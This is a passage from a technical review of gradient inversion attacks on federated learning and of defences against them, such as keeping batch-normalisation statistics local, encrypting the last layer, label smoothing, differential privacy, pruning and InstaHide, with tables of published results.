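Other recent attacks avoid this dispute by exploiting fully connected layers. Dividing such a layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient normally gives only a mixture of the inputs in a batch. With ReLU, however, only the images that activate a neuron contribute to its gradient. If just one image in the batch activates a neuron, the division recovers that image exactly.

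*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses each recovered image to help recover the next. Suppose one neuron responds only to image A, a second to A and B, and a third to A, B and C. The attacker recovers A from the first neuron's gradient, calculates A's contribution to the whole gradient and subtracts it. The second neuron's gradient then depends only on B, so the attacker can recover B and subtract its contribution in the same way, leaving only C's contribution in the third.

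To subtract an image, the attacker needs its label. The attacker runs the recovered image through a copy of the model and tries every label until one reproduces the observed bias gradient. If none fits, the candidate was a mixture, and the attacker rejects it. The table shows the percentage of each batch that an honest-but-curious server recovered:

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
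|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 21.5 |
| MNIST | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| HARUS (tables of phone motion data) | 100 | 47.5 | 11.5 |

The experiments behind the paper's ImageNet result used a randomly initialised network with two fully connected layers and 1,000 hidden neurons, although the abstract refers to an "honestly trained network". Training changes which neurons respond to which images, so the rates could differ on a trained model. The experiments also used 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than the arithmetic normally used in training, and rounding errors matter more when each recovery depends on earlier subtractions.

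Unusual images are the most exposed, because they activate neurons that few other images activate. In one batch of 256, the chain recovered 61 images, mostly atypical ones, and then stopped. A malicious server can prolong the chain by changing the first layer's biases, and one version of this attack recovered 98% of a batch of 300 ImageNet images.

These results are compatible with those of Valadi and colleagues, because the attack requires a fully connected first layer and a single local step, and none of the image models they compared begins with such a layer. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave networks with convolutional first layers to future work.

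### Fully connected layers deeper in the network

*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) uses the mixtures themselves. After the division, each mixture's coefficients sum to 1, so all the mixtures lie in the smallest flat space that contains the layer's inputs. An honest-but-curious server can calculate this space if enough neurons are active. For 16 CIFAR-10 images, the space normally has 15 dimensions, so the attacker can search over 240 numbers (15 per image) instead of 49,152 pixel values.

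The best version had an LPIPS of 0.206 on a trained network of three fully connected layers with batches of 64 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.482 for Geiping and colleagues' attack. How well the method works depends on how many neurons are active. The same version reached 0.092 with 128 images from Tiny-ImageNet and Leaky ReLU, which keeps every neuron active. With ordinary ReLU, at most ten neurons in the second layer were active, and LPIPS worsened to 0.664.

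The attack also works on the three fully connected layers at the end of VGG-16, an older convolutional network. It recovers the features entering those layers, and a separate step turns them into images. For batches of 64 ImageNet photographs, the features recovered by one version of the attack had a cosine similarity of 0.791 with the true ones when the attacker didn't know the labels, and 0.991 when the labels were given. An earlier method that ignores labels scored 0.922, so the best attack can depend on whether the attacker knows the labels, even without batch normalisation.

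VGG-16 leaks more than the modern classifiers that resisted the attack because its first fully connected layer receives a much more detailed representation of the image. The modern classifiers summarise the image in one feature vector and pass it to a single last layer.

*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses fully connected layers deeper in the network but requires a malicious server. The server changes the weights and biases but not the architecture. It gives all the neurons in one layer the same weights but different thresholds. Two neurons with neighbouring thresholds then differ only by the images that fall between those thresholds. If only one image does, the attacker can isolate its features. With two such layers of 1,024 neurons each, the expected recovery rate for a batch of 384 images is over 80%.

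The attacker still has to turn the features into an image. The server sets the convolutional layers after the first to pass their input through unchanged, so the features stay close to a simple transformation of the pixels. The attacker then looks for the simplest image that fits the features, since natural images can be described by a few non-zero coefficients.

Gong and colleagues tested this attack on a four-layer convolutional network and a four-layer fully connected one. Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because they convert a maximum squared error of 0.25 into a minimum PSNR of 54 dB, which is correct only for pixel values between 0 and 255. The method assumes inputs scaled to a variance of 1, where a squared error of 0.25 means an error of half a standard deviation. Because the attack alters the model's weights, it falls outside the honest-but-curious setting that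 Valadi and colleagues studied, and a client that inspects the model might notice the change.

### The Swedish heart-failure pilot

Fully connected networks are common for tabular data, which two healthcare providers used in the Swedish pilot. According to Valadi and colleagues, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection acknowledged in its 2023 report that gradient inversion was difficult, but said that it could still allow someone to reconstruct another participant's private information. They say the project wasn't extended because of the authority's conclusion.

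Their own experiments can't show whether the authority was too cautious, because they tested only image models, and they say it is unclear whether their findings apply to other data. One attack perfectly recovered 64 motion-sensor records, which suggests some tabular models may be easier to attack than modern image classifiers. But that attack used the exact gradient of one batch from an untrained network, whereas the pilot's providers shared model weights. The risk would depend on the model's first layer, the batch size, the number of local steps and whether anyone could see one provider's update on its own.

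According to Valadi and colleagues, Sweden's official position has since shifted towards treating federated learning as a way to share data responsibly, provided that each project assesses its specific privacy risks. They cite a 2026 government inquiry as part of this shift.

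## Does withholding batch-normalisation statistics protect the images?

Huang and colleagues recommended in 2021 that clients withhold their running statistics. This doesn't change any training step, because clients don't use those statistics in training mode. The attacker can then no longer use them as targets when reconstructing the private batch. But the gradient that clients send is unchanged, so it contains as much information about the images as before, and the last-layer gradient still reveals the labels.

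### Keeping the statistics on the client

A batch-normalisation layer stores four numbers for each channel: a running mean, a running variance, a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$. *Siloed Federated Learning for Multi-Centric Histopathology Datasets* (Andreux, Ogier du Terrail and colleagues, 2020) proposed SiloBN, in which clients share the scale and shift but keep the mean and variance local. *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) kept all four on the client.

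Both methods were mainly meant to improve accuracy when clients' images look different, for example because hospitals use different scanners or tissue stains. If a channel's mean is 0.2 at one hospital and 1.0 at another, subtracting the average of 0.6 centres neither hospital's activations. With local statistics, each hospital centres its own activations before passing them to the shared layers.

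Andreux and colleagues trained small networks to detect tumours in patches of lymph-node tissue, using one dataset from two hospitals and another from five. The table shows the mean area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random tumour patch above a random healthy one. The federated clients took ten local steps per round.

| Training method | Batch normalisation? | Two hospitals | Five hospitals |
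|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled in one place | Yes | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Each hospital alone | Yes | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| FedAvg, statistics shared | Yes | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| SiloBN | Yes | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| FedAvg | No | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Keeping the statistics local performed considerably better than FedAvg here. Removing batch normalisation altogether worked about as well, but Andreux and colleagues acknowledge that their network was shallower than standard ones, which favours the version without batch normalisation.

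FedBN also improved accuracy. Averaging the published results over the clients in each dataset gives these percentages:

| Dataset | Clients | Each client alone | FedAvg | FedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from five sources | 5 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 85.2 |
| Office-Caltech10 (objects photographed with different cameras) | 4 | 65.1 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| DomainNet (photographs, sketches and other styles) | 6 | 42.8 | 41.5 | 48.0 |
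| ABIDE (brain scans for autism diagnosis) | 4 | 63.3 | 67.8 | 68.7 |

The gains were uneven. Accuracy on house numbers rose from 62.9% to 71.0%, but no other digit dataset gained more than 1.5 points. One of the four brain-scan centres did worse with FedBN than with FedAvg. The digit clients all had the same mix of labels, so that test doesn't measure how well FedBN works when clients hold different classes.

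The main drawback is that training produces a separate model for each client. Chen and colleagues therefore regard both methods as personalised learning, which can't produce a global model. A hospital that joins later has to calculate its own statistics from a batch of images before it can classify any of them. Andreux and colleagues tested this by training on the two-hospital dataset and moving the model to the five-hospital one. They report a higher average AUC than the 0.92 they got from FedAvg without batch normalisation.

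A new FedBN client also needs a scale and shift for every channel. Li and colleagues gave it the average of the existing clients' values, so those clients must eventually release what they had withheld. On two sets of distorted MNIST digits, this gave accuracies of 92.5% and 94.6%, about one point above FedAvg. The test was fairly easy because one of the original clients had trained on MNIST.

Clients could also stop tracking running statistics. *Rethinking Normalization Methods in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a 2020 method that does this for privacy and always normalises with the current batch's statistics. The drawback is that the model's output for one image then depends on the other images in the batch.

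### What the server can still work out

Under SiloBN, the server still has the client's gradient and every learned weight. It can normalise trial images with their own mean and variance, so it lacks only the targets for the statistics penalty. Valadi and colleagues found, on a small-image network, that statistics from other data can partly replace these targets. FedLeak worked without them, although its clients may not have been in training mode.

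Hatamizadeh and colleagues were more optimistic, writing that gradient inversion fails if clients don't send their statistics, and they suggested FedBN as a remedy. Their evidence was that Geiping and colleagues' attack failed to reconstruct one chest X-ray. That attack treated the client's statistics as fixed when they were changing. The failure shows that an attacker can't ignore batch normalisation, but one who estimates the missing statistics might still succeed.

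FedBN should be harder to attack than SiloBN, because the server can't calculate the exact gradient of a trial image without the client's scale and shift. For a ResNet-50, the client would hide 53,120 learned numbers. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that their attack failed when it started from the wrong model weights, and say that hiding only the most important layers can be enough. But the server normally knows every scale and shift in the first round, because they start at standard values or come from a shared pre-trained model. In later rounds, it could treat them as extra unknowns in the search.

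Neither Andreux and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured how much privacy their method adds, and both left this to future work. No 2025 or 2026 study appears to attack SiloBN or FedBN directly. Huang and colleagues' recommendation is still sensible for clients that want personalised models, since it improves accuracy and denies the attacker useful information. However, it is weak as a sole defence for small images. In their own test on a batch of 16, hiding the private statistics weakened the attack, but the attacker lost only some of the details.

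### Sharing only a total, or waiting until training ends

A project that needs one global model has to combine the clients' statistics somehow, but the server doesn't need to see each client's values. For each channel, client $k$ can report its number of activations $n_k$, their sum $S_k$ and the sum of their squares $Q_k$. The server needs only the totals:

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_k S_k}{\sum_k n_k}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sum_k Q_k}{\sum_k n_k} - \mu^2$$

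Suppose one client has 100 activations with a mean of 0.2, another has 300 with a mean of 1.0, and both have a variance of 1. The activations sum to 320 and their squares sum to 704, so the overall mean is 0.8 and the overall variance is 1.12. FedAvg would average the two variances and get 1, which ignores the difference between the clients' means.

Because the calculation uses only sums, secure aggregation can hide each client's contribution. *Stratify* (2025) suggests homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add numbers while they are encrypted. Hiding the contributions needn't reduce accuracy, because the server gets the same totals.

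The totals are most useful if every client calculates its statistics with the same weights. For this reason, each client in Chen and colleagues' method, Hybrid Batch Normalisation, measures its data with the server's current model before training. The method reached 78.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.8% for ordinary batch normalisation. Accuracy fell to 72.3% when clients instead tracked the statistics during training.

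Sending the server batch-normalisation statistics for a fixed set of images was not designed as a defence, and without encryption it could increase the leak. The server would know the weights used to calculate the statistics, and the values would not be blended with older ones. For a client with only a few images, they would be close to the exact batch statistics that an attacker wants. FedTAN, the method in *Why Batch Normalization Damage Federated Learning on Non-IID Data?*, carries a similar risk because clients upload statistics for the current batch layer by layer.

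Even with perfect aggregation, the server learns what is typical of the clients' combined data. If it receives each client's gradient separately, it can use those typical values as targets when attacking one client's gradient. Aggregating only the statistics therefore leaves the server in much the same position as Huang and colleagues' attacker, who learned the final running statistics but not those of any single batch.

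Releasing the statistics only after training also gives limited protection against that attacker, because the server can store every gradient and begin its attack once the statistics arrive. The delay has few drawbacks, though. Hybrid Batch Normalisation needs just one extra round at the end to match the statistics to the final weights, and calculating them from 128 random images per client lowered accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. The main drawback is that the server can't test the model in inference mode during training. No study appears to have compared reconstructions with and without aggregation of the statistics alone.

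### Replacing the layer with group or layer normalisation

Group normalisation splits a layer's channels into groups and calculates a separate mean and variance for each group in each image. With a single group containing all the channels, it becomes layer normalisation, as *Experimenting with Normalization Layers in Federated Learning on non-IID scenarios* (2023) explains. If $G$ is the set of activations in one group of image $i$, the mean is

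$$\mu_{i,G} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j \in G} x_{ij}$$

and the variance follows in the same way. No other image enters the formula, so the layer can make the same calculation during training and afterwards. It has no running statistics to store or send.

A client that uses group normalisation still sends a gradient, and this gradient is in some ways simpler to attack. It is the average of the gradients that the images would produce separately, whereas with batch normalisation each image affects how the layer normalises the others. The attacker also doesn't have to guess the client's normalisation mode. However, each image's normalisation still depends on its own private activations, which may hinder the attacker's search for the images.

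The available experiments don't show which effect is stronger. Valadi and colleagues had mixed results attacking layer-normalised classifiers, which also differed in other ways. A fair test would replace batch normalisation with group normalisation in an otherwise identical network and repeat the attack. No 2025 or 2026 study appears to do this.

Many comparisons of accuracy exist, but their results are inconsistent. *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning* (2019) divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among five clients. When the clients synchronised after every step, group normalisation reached 79.2% accuracy, as high as with evenly divided data. Under FedAvg it lost 8.9 percentage points. *Machine Learning Systems for Highly-Distributed and Rapidly-Growing Data* (2019), a longer account of the same experiments, reports that this loss was 19.8 points smaller than batch normalisation's,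 which implies that batch normalisation lost 28.7 points.

Chen and colleagues found batch normalisation much more competitive under FedAvg. The table gives their test accuracy in percent:

| Test | Batch | Group | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, moderately uneven labels, 100 clients | 75.8 | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| CIFAR-10, moderately uneven labels, 1,000 clients | 61.3 | 52.2 | 51.6 |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven labels, 100 clients | 69.6 | 68.8 | 66.2 |
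| CIFAR-100, moderately uneven labels, 100 clients | 45.8 | 47.1 | 46.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, very uneven labels, 500 clients | 24.0 | 19.7 | 19.7 |

Batch size explains part of the variation. On CIFAR-100, group normalisation was 1.8 points better with batches of two, where batch statistics are unreliable, but 3.8 points worse with batches of 32. Chen and colleagues used only two groups, which is close to layer normalisation, and a different number might have worked better.

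The effect of replacing batch normalisation also depends on the network. With pre-trained models on CIFAR-100, group normalisation was slightly better in two ResNets but about three points worse in two VGG networks. FedTAN beat group normalisation by 7.7 points on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, but it requires clients to send the statistics that a cautious client would withhold. Replacing batch normalisation can therefore reduce accuracy by anywhere from zero to about nine points.

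### Why per-example clipping rules out ordinary batch normalisation

Clients that use differentially private training may have to replace the layer anyway. In the usual method, DP-SGD, a client calculates a gradient $g_i$ for each image, shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds them up and then adds random noise:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \text{noise}$$

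If each gradient depends on only one image, removing an image changes the sum by at most $C$. The client can then add enough noise to hide a change of that size.

This argument fails when batch normalisation runs in training mode, because every image contributes to the batch mean and variance, so removing one image can alter all the other gradients. Clipping limits the length of each gradient but not its direction, and a gradient of length $C$ that reverses direction changes by $2C$. For a batch of $B$ images, the limit on the total change therefore rises from $C$ to $C + 2C(B-1)$, which is $127C$ when $B = 64$. The actual change would usually be far smaller, but differential privacy has to hold in the worst case. Noise chosen for a change of $C$ therefore no longer guarantees the stated $\epsilon$. If the client also sends its running statistics without noise, the guarantee does not cover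 them.

Group and layer normalisation avoid the problem, as do fixed statistics from public data. Batch normalisation can still work with methods that clip a client's finished update and add noise to it, provided they do the same to the batch-normalisation statistics. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested DP-SGD on a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation but didn't discuss the conflict. Their leakage results under DP-SGD are for a client with a single image, so there were no other images for it to affect. If they clipped per example, the clients with larger batches would not have had the usual formal guarantee.

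### Freezing the statistics

A client can also normalise with stored statistics that never change. The server already has them, so the update contains no new statistics. *An Efficient Industrial Federated Learning Framework for AIoT* (2022) used this approach to fine-tune a face-recognition model on separate devices. The aim was accuracy. The pre-trained model had seen far more images than any one device held, so its statistics were likely to be more representative.

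FixBN, from *Making Batch Normalization Great in Federated Deep Learning*, starts training with ordinary batch normalisation, then freezes the statistics partway through at the averages the server has collected. In Chen and colleagues' main comparison, FixBN beat ordinary batch normalisation in seven of eight settings, by up to 1.9 percentage points, and lost by 1.3 in the other. One of those wins is doubtful because another table gives FixBN a lower score, slightly below ordinary batch normalisation, on what appears to be the same test. *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* (2024) adds that FixBN performs worse before the switch and that its users must know the total number of training steps in advance.

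FixBN gives little protection before the switch, because clients are still sharing their statistics. After the switch, the attacker has no private statistics to use as targets but can reproduce the client's normalisation exactly. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that assuming the attacker can do this is realistic when normalisation is fixed, though generous otherwise.

Valadi and colleagues' experiments suggest that, with some networks, a client could leak more by freezing its batch-normalisation statistics than by sending them. Their attack on the post-activation ResNet-18 failed in training mode, even with the exact batch statistics, but succeeded when the client used frozen ones. Two object detectors resisted the attack even with frozen statistics, so the effect depends on the network.

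## Can the labels be hidden in the last layer's gradient?

Every label-counting attack described so far reads the last layer's gradient, so the obvious defence is to encrypt it. Homomorphic encryption would still let the server combine the clients' updates, but Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, cite estimates that it can increase communication by 10 to 100 times and computation by a similar factor. Some designs therefore encrypt only the most revealing part of the update, such as the last layer.

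Gu and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which gradient entries to encrypt. Encrypting the largest entries generally worked well against gradient matching. But they gave the attacker the correct labels, so their results don't show whether partial encryption hides the labels.

### How GDBR recovers the missing gradient

Zhang and Chow (2024), in *GDBR*, showed that an attacker can often count the labels without seeing the last layer's gradient. Suppose a network ends in two fully connected layers and the client encrypts only the last one. The visible layer has weights $V$, receives inputs $x$, applies ReLU and outputs the feature vector $h$. The attack has four steps:

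1. For each neuron $k$ in the visible layer, multiply every gradient entry by the matching weight and add up the products. For a single image, and ignoring biases, the sum is

$$\sum_j \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V_{kj}}\,V_{kj} = h_k\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_k}$$

2. Divide by an estimate of $h_k$ to get the gradient at the features.
3. Work forwards through the last layer's weights $W$. Backpropagation computed the gradient at the features as $W^{\top}(p-q)$, so the attacker can reverse it:

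$$p - q = (WW^{\top})^{-1}\,W\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

4. Apply the counting identity, then round to whole numbers that add up to the batch size.

The first step works because the gradients of an active neuron's weights are its inputs multiplied by $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial h_k$. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 2) and inputs (3, 1) outputs 5. If the gradient at its output is 0.1, its weights have gradients (0.3, 0.1). Multiplying each weight by its gradient and adding the results gives 0.5, and dividing that by the output, 5, recovers 0.1. An attacker who estimated the output as 4 would get 0.125 instead.

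With a batch, the attacker sees only averages and has to assume that all the images produce similar features and similar predicted probabilities. The first assumption lets one estimate of $h$ stand for the whole batch. The second is stricter than necessary, because the counting identity uses only the mean prediction. The attacker estimates the features and the probabilities by feeding other images, or random noise, through the model.

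Zhang and Chow checked these assumptions on a ResNet-18 with 512 CIFAR-100 images. The probabilities for five classes clustered around 0.01, as uniform guessing among 100 classes would give. They describe the network as trained, but an accurate network would give each image's correct class a probability near 1. The check therefore supports the assumptions only for a model that has learned little.

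### How accurate GDBR is, and where it fails

The main tests used random batches of 64 images and 1,000 auxiliary images. Zhang and Chow scored the label counts by dividing the overlap between the true and recovered lists of labels by the union of the two lists. This is stricter than the share of labels recovered, since a score of 80% means about 89% of the labels were correct. GDBR scored between 80.7%, for LeNet on MNIST, and 95.2%, for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With random noise instead of auxiliary images, it still scored 80% to 92%.

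GDBR also beat both LLG and the method from Geng and colleagues in almost every setting. But Zhang and Chow gave those two attacks a scrambled version of the last layer's gradient, so the results don't show how GDBR compares with an attack that has the real one.

The attack has several limits:

- **It needs the last layer's weights.** The server knows these in the first round, because it chose them. After that, it sees only encrypted updates to them, so the attack works mainly at the start of training.
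- **It may need a different architecture.** A ResNet averages its final feature maps before the last layer, and this averaging step has no weights. Zhang and Chow replaced it with a convolution that does have weights. They call the server semi-honest, but a server that changes the model in this way is malicious in the sense used here, and clients could notice the change.
- **It depends on which layer is visible.** In a six-layer fully connected network, gradients from layers further from the output gave worse results. On VGG-11, accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker used the first of the three fully connected layers.
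- **Several local steps can disrupt it.** On SVHN with batches of 32, the score fell from about 70% after one step to between 10% and 26% after four. On MNIST it fell only from about 82% to between 62% and 66%.
- **It is weaker on transformers.** On a small vision transformer, it scored 54% to 70% with auxiliary images and 32% to 55% with random noise.

Zhang and Chow also gave the last layers unusual starting weights, all positive. Switching to standard starting weights on the six-layer network reduced accuracy only slightly.

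*Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) analyses partial encryption on the assumption that the server can't alter the architecture. This assumption would rule out GDBR's attack on ResNets, but not on networks that already end in several fully connected layers.

### Labels affect every layer's gradient

Backpropagation starts from $p - q$ and passes it backwards through the network, so the label affects the gradient of every earlier layer. Encrypting the last layer's gradient hides the label where it is easiest to read, but the same information remains in the earlier layers' gradients, where it is harder to extract.

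Evidence from split learning supports this. In split learning, one party holds the inputs and the first part of a network, while another holds the rest of the network and the labels. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (2021) tested whether the first party could infer labels from the gradients it received. Without protection, even the gradient at the network's first layer revealed the labels very consistently. This attack is easier than GDBR because the attacker sees a separate gradient for each example.

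Encrypting more layers should make the attack harder, but it also adds overhead. Clients could instead choose their own last layers and never share them, so GDBR would not have the weights it needs even in the first round. Each client would then have its own classifier, and the project would no longer produce one complete global model.

### Removing the bias

Removing the bias also removes its gradient, the most direct source of label counts. *Harmful Bias* (Gat and Sharif, 2024) tested an attack that infers the counts from this gradient. The attack treats the mean prediction as zero for an untrained model, and uses a constant or an estimate from auxiliary data for a trained one. It was the most successful attack in 45 of 52 cases and worked better than the other attacks against most defences, but it failed when the bias was removed.

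Removing the bias also blocks iLRG, which divides by the bias gradient, and the published form of RLU, which uses the change in the bias. It doesn't stop iDLG, GradInversion's rule, LLG or the rank-based attack, because these use the weight gradient. Removing the bias appears to have little effect on accuracy, so it is a worthwhile precaution, but it isn't enough by itself.

### Activations that can be negative

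LLG's row sums are reliable only if the features sum to a positive number. If the features are (0.6, −0.5, −0.3), they sum to −0.2. A true class with a multiplier of −0.7 then has a row sum of +0.14, so it looks absent.

Chen and Vikalo measured how much this matters. The table gives the percentage of labels recovered from one batch on an untrained network, first with ReLU and then with an activation that can be negative:

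| Dataset and activations | LLG+ | Geng and colleagues' method | iLRG | RLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ReLU / tanh | 98.4 / 6.3 | 90.6 / 83.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU / ELU | 98.1 / 92.5 | 98.2 / 93.2 | 97.9 / 93.6 | 100 / 99.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ReLU / SELU | 93.2 / 10.4 | 94.3 / 85.5 | 99.2 / 98.2 | 100 / 100 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ReLU / SiLU | 93.8 / 79.4 | 66.6 / 53.4 | 99.5 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

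Tanh and SELU activations almost completely defeat LLG+ but barely affect iLRG and RLU, which use the bias. Negative activations also undermine GradInversion's rule, but not the rank-based attack. GDBR's derivation relies on ReLU, and Zhang and Chow leave other activations to future work.

A client that removed the bias and used tanh would therefore block most of the counting attacks as published. An attacker could probably adapt, though. If the images have similar features, with an average of $\bar h$, multiplying the weight gradient $G$ by this average gives

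$$\frac{G\,\bar h}{\|\bar h\|^2} \approx \bar p - \frac{n}{B}$$

where $n$ is the vector of label counts. The right-hand side is the missing bias gradient. This works whatever the signs of the features, and an attacker could estimate $\bar h$ from auxiliary images. It should work best on untrained models, whose features vary least.

### Soft and randomised labels

Label smoothing and mixup can defeat iDLG's sign rule, but an attacker who knows which of them the client used can usually still recover the soft label of a single image. In a batch, label smoothing of strength $\alpha$ changes the counting identity only slightly:

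$$n_c = \frac{B}{1-\alpha}\left(\bar p_c - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_c} - \frac{\alpha}{C}\right)$$

Suppose a client trains on a batch of 64 images in a ten-class task, with label smoothing of strength $\alpha = 0.1$. An attacker who ignores the smoothing would count 18.64 images for a class that has 20, and 0.64 for a class that has none. Rounding would give the absent class one image, but the overall proportions would be nearly right. An attacker who knows $\alpha$, which is often part of the shared training configuration, can remove the error completely.

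Mixup can hide even less. A common implementation pairs each image with another from the same batch and uses one blending ratio for all the pairs. Each image then contributes, say, 60% of its label to one blend and 40% to another, so the total for each class doesn't change. Mixup still disrupts attacks that rely on one-hot labels, such as the rank-based attack, but an attacker who can estimate the mean prediction recovers the original label counts.

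Label differential privacy offers a formal guarantee. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (2022) describes it as a weaker form of differential privacy that protects only the labels and treats the inputs as public or non-sensitive. In its simplest version, the client randomly changes some labels before training. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), protecting only the labels is much easier than protecting the whole record, so it should reduce accuracy less.

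Under this scheme, the last layer's gradient reveals only the randomised labels, which gives each image some deniability. The attacker can still estimate the original proportions by correcting for how often labels are randomised. Suppose 60 of 100 scans show a disease, and each label has a 50% chance of being replaced by a coin flip. On average, 55 scans will carry the disease label, and the attacker can estimate the original 60 with a typical error of about nine. More batches of new scans would make the estimate of the hospital's disease rate more precise. The scheme also doesn't protect the scans, which may show the disease if the attacker can rebuild them.

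### Sending less of the gradient

*Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training* proposed protecting labels by compressing the gradient. With Sign-SGD, the client sends only the sign of each entry, and with GradDrop, it sets small entries to zero. Both significantly reduced the success of the paper's own rank-based attack. The paper didn't measure the effect on model accuracy and relied on earlier work for it.

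Compression works against this attack because it generally changes the gradient's rank, so the attacker can no longer find the space spanned by the images' vectors $p - q$. It doesn't necessarily stop simpler attacks. For a single image, Sign-SGD preserves the signs that iDLG uses. In a batch with non-negative features, a minus sign in a class's row still proves that the class is present. Sign-SGD should therefore be better at hiding how many images a class has than at hiding whether the class is present.

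### Choosing what goes into a batch

Averaging hides which image has which label, because reordering the batch doesn't change the gradient. The label counts don't depend on the order either, so averaging doesn't hide them. If every image belongs to the same class, the counts reveal every label.

Larger batches make exact label counts harder to recover but don't hide the proportions. If the attacker's estimate of the mean prediction for a class is off by 0.01, the count for that class is off by 0.3 images in a batch of 32 and by about five in a batch of 512. In both cases, the class's estimated share of the batch is off by one percentage point. The estimate may improve with batch size, because the average prediction over many images varies less.

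Zhang and Chow tested GDBR on batches with different mixes of labels. The scores for label counts, in percent, were:

| Dataset and network | Random | Equal classes | Some classes only | Unbalanced | One class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 80.7 | 83.0 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 86.3 |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 85.6 | 81.6 | 85.2 | 90.1 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 84.1 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 89.8 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 94.3 |
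| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 98.8 |

GradInversion's rule fails when labels repeat, but repeated labels did not consistently protect against GDBR. GDBR's best score on every dataset came from unbalanced or single-class batches.

When classes are equal, GDBR may do worse than guessing the same number of images for every class. It scored 81% to 83% on the three ten-class datasets. If each batch of 64 images was split as evenly as possible among the ten classes, guessing six or seven images per class would have scored at least 88%. The attack that Perifanis and Pavlidis ran on combined updates had the same weakness, and with ten clients it did worse than an equal guess.

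A client could therefore hide its real class proportions by putting equal numbers of every class in each batch. But a hospital with few cases of a disease would have to reuse them often or discard many other images, and the model would learn from a distorted mix of classes. A hospital with no cases couldn't balance its batches, and the counts might show that the class was missing.

### Recent defences from vertical federated learning

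Several recent defences for vertical federated learning aim to protect labels directly. In this setting, the parties hold different information about the same people, and one party tries to infer labels that only another party has. *LADSG* (2025) substitutes similar gradients for the real ones and reports both the attacks' success and the loss of accuracy. *VMask* (2025) masks selected layers to keep label leakage below a chosen limit. Neither was designed for a server that receives batch-averaged gradients from clients with their own labels.

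The defence in *LEA* (2026) would be easier to transfer to ordinary federated learning. The party with the labels replaces them with secret codes, so an attacker without the code table can only guess at random. The defence fails if the attacker has many labelled examples. In ordinary federated learning, clients could agree on a secret numbering of the classes. The server would still see, for example, that one unnamed class made up 90% of a client's data. Once the model was reasonably accurate, a server with a few labelled images could identify that class by running them through the model.

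## How well do noise, pruning, input mixing and secure aggregation work?

Withholding batch-normalisation statistics or encrypting the last layer protects one part of the client update, while general defences act on all of it. Clients can prune most of the gradient, add noise to it, train on blended images, or use secure aggregation so that the server sees only the sum of their updates. Researchers have judged these defences mainly by how well an attacker can still rebuild the images, often after giving the attacker the labels. Good results on this test therefore don't show that the labels are safe, and the algebra of the last layer suggests that labels still leak under several of these defences.

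### Pruning and input mixing

A client that prunes its gradient sets the smallest entries to zero and sends the rest. Zhu and colleagues proposed this in 2019 and found that removing more than 70% of the entries made the images rebuilt from the gradient unrecognisable. Huang and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using a stronger attack by Geiping and colleagues. They gave the attacker the labels and the exact batch statistics.

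Huang and colleagues also tested two ways of disguising the training images. MixUp blends images together, in this case four or six at a time instead of two. InstaHide also flips the sign of randomly chosen pixel values in the blend so that the result looks like noise. The attacker has to recover the blended images from the gradients and then separate them. To make this easier, they gave the attacker gradients from 20 epochs and revealed which images were in each blend and in what proportions.

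| Defence | Test accuracy (%) | LPIPS, batch of 1 | LPIPS, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 70% pruned | 93.0 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| 90% pruned | 90.6 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 99.9% pruned | 83.6 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| MixUp, four images per blend | 92.3 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| InstaHide, four images per blend | 90.0 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 90% pruned, with InstaHide | 86.1 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Images reconstructed from gradients were still recognisable after pruning removed 90% of the gradient entries. The amount of data left helps explain this, because a tenth of ResNet-18's gradient is still over a million numbers, and a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values. Huang and colleagues concluded that pruning alone might have to remove 99.9% of the entries, which lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Combining 90% pruning with InstaHide protected the images better and lowered accuracy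 by about seven points.

MixUp was a weak defence. With batches of 16, the attack scored 0.34 with MixUp and 0.45 without a defence, probably because the attacker had 20 epochs of gradients in one case and a single gradient in the other.

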